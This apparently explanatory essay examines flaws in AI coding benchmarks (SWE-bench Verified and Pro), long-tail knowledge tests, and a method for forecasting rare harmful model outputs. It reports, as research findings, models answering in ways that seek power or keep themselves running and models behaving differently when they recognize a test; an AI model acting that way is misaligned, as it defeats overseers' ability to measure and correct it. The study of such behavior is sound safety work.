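SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. A model receives the description of a reported problem, along with the code as it was at the time, and has to fix the problem. It passes if its code passes automatic tests that it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after expert engineers had screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark. The set became a standard measure of coding ability, and the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent between August 2025 and February 2026.

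In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported two separate faults in the benchmark, one of them in its automatic tests. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It judged 59.4 percent to have serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

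The figure of 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were hard to solve. Nobody audited the benchmark's other 362 tasks. The figure corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of all 500. If none of the 82 could be solved, the best possible score would be 83.6 percent, not far above the 80.9 percent that models had already reached.

The other fault was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have learned in training. The models were a version of OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For certain tasks, all three reproduced the official fix or specific wording from the task. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than its identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them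 to the other models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so nobody can use the audit to estimate r or correct a score.

Flawed tests lower the score by rejecting correct solutions, while contamination raises it. The two faults also interact, because a model that has seen the official fix may know the function name that an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a detail that the tests required but the task description omitted. That detail appeared in the project's later release notes.

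OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Within eight months, the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. A second audit concluded that roughly 30 percent of those tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

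Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete solutions. By the agents' count, these make up 4.1 percent of the benchmark, and other faults affect 23.3 percent. If no model could pass a task with those other faults, the highest possible score would be 76.7 percent. The best models scored higher, so they must have passed some tasks with those faults, either by guessing what the tests required or by already knowing it. The rapid rise probably reflects mostly real progress, since unfair tests alone can't raise a score by 57 points. But 80.3 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often these models would solve new tasks of the same kind.

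### Facts that are rare in training text

Even a clean test may be a poor measure of a model's knowledge of obscure subjects. A poet's birthplace can't be worked out from other facts, so a model without a search tool has to memorize it, as in Feldman's theory. For each question in collections such as TriviaQA, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

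The document count is a rough measure. In a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained some relevant information. People with access to the source text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't harder in other ways. As a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy was much lower after the second training on questions that had originally had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents had raised accuracy.

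Larger models did better, but the researchers extended the trend and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the estimate is a weak guide to current systems. Giving the model a relevant document along with the question worked much better. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) similarly grouped questions by document count and found that looking up matching training documents substantially increased the number of correct answers when the model had been trained on only a few related documents.

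Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so a model's average score is weak evidence of how well it would serve a historian who asks mainly about obscure people. Search tools can help a model with rare facts, but they also let it look up the benchmark.

### Failures that appear once in a million uses

For some failures, such as giving instructions for making a chemical weapon, the average matters less than whether the failure ever happens. Suppose a model fails this way in one of every million responses. A test with 5,000 prompts has only a 0.5 percent chance of revealing the failure, but it would be expected ten times in 10 million uses. Finding no failures in 5,000 independent cases provides little reassurance, since that result is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.06 percent, or 6,000 failures in 10 million uses.

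Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method that gets more information from each test prompt. A model's response to a prompt varies from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that produces a safe answer today may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*, p. The forecast takes five steps:

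1. Collect a few hundred or a thousand prompts of the kind the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate p for each prompt. The tester can sample many responses and count the harmful ones. If a particular sentence stands for the failure, a single calculation gives the model's probability of writing it.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
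4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = a·ψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score higher than ψ.
5. Extend the line. Among n prompts, the highest score should be near the point where S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this back to a probability.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of three standard patterns, and this method assumes the Gumbel distribution, which is one of the three.

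Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has gone from −6 to −4. The straight line means that every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. It becomes −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to have a p of about 1.7 percent, although none of the test prompts would normally have produced the failure even in a thousand attempts.

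The same line can be used to forecast the share of prompts with a p above some threshold, or the chance that at least one response in a whole deployment is harmful. That chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

and it can be high even if every single p is tiny. With 100,000 prompts and a p of one in 100,000 for each, it is 63 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from much larger ones. They also studied 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions a business gives a model, to see which led the model to choose answers that increased its power or kept it running. For comparison, they made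 the same forecasts with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What the researchers forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p for a specific harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with a high p for a key harmful word | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
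| Chance of at least one specific harmful sentence, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest p for a misaligned multiple-choice answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The new method did better on every measure, but some of its errors were large. Across all settings, 72 percent of its forecasts of the highest p for a harmful sentence were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of more than 3,000. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method underestimated the highest p 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

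Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, so they missed answers that gave the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. Here p was the probability that an answer contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest p were off by an average of 17 percentage points, but correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50 percent in three quarters of cases.

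The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of prompts, by a factor of at most about a thousand, and acknowledge that real attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. The forecast also relies on ten prompts. If one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that always works, a sample of 1,000 has only a 2 percent chance of including one, and the line through the other prompts won't reflect it. The method can therefore forecast rare responses to familiar kinds of prompt but can miss responses to unfamiliar kinds. It also stops working if a developer trains the model to refuse the prompts used for the forecast, since this may lower their p without making other prompts safer.

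A model can behave differently in testing than in ordinary use, even on identical prompts, if it recognizes that it is being tested. Angulo and colleagues leave this out of their classification because recognizing a test gives the model no information about the answers, but they note that it also threatens the assumptions behind a measurement. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to one prompt in 1,000, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine in ten test prompts, 10,000 of them will produce about one harmful response, compared with about ten from the same prompts in ordinary use.
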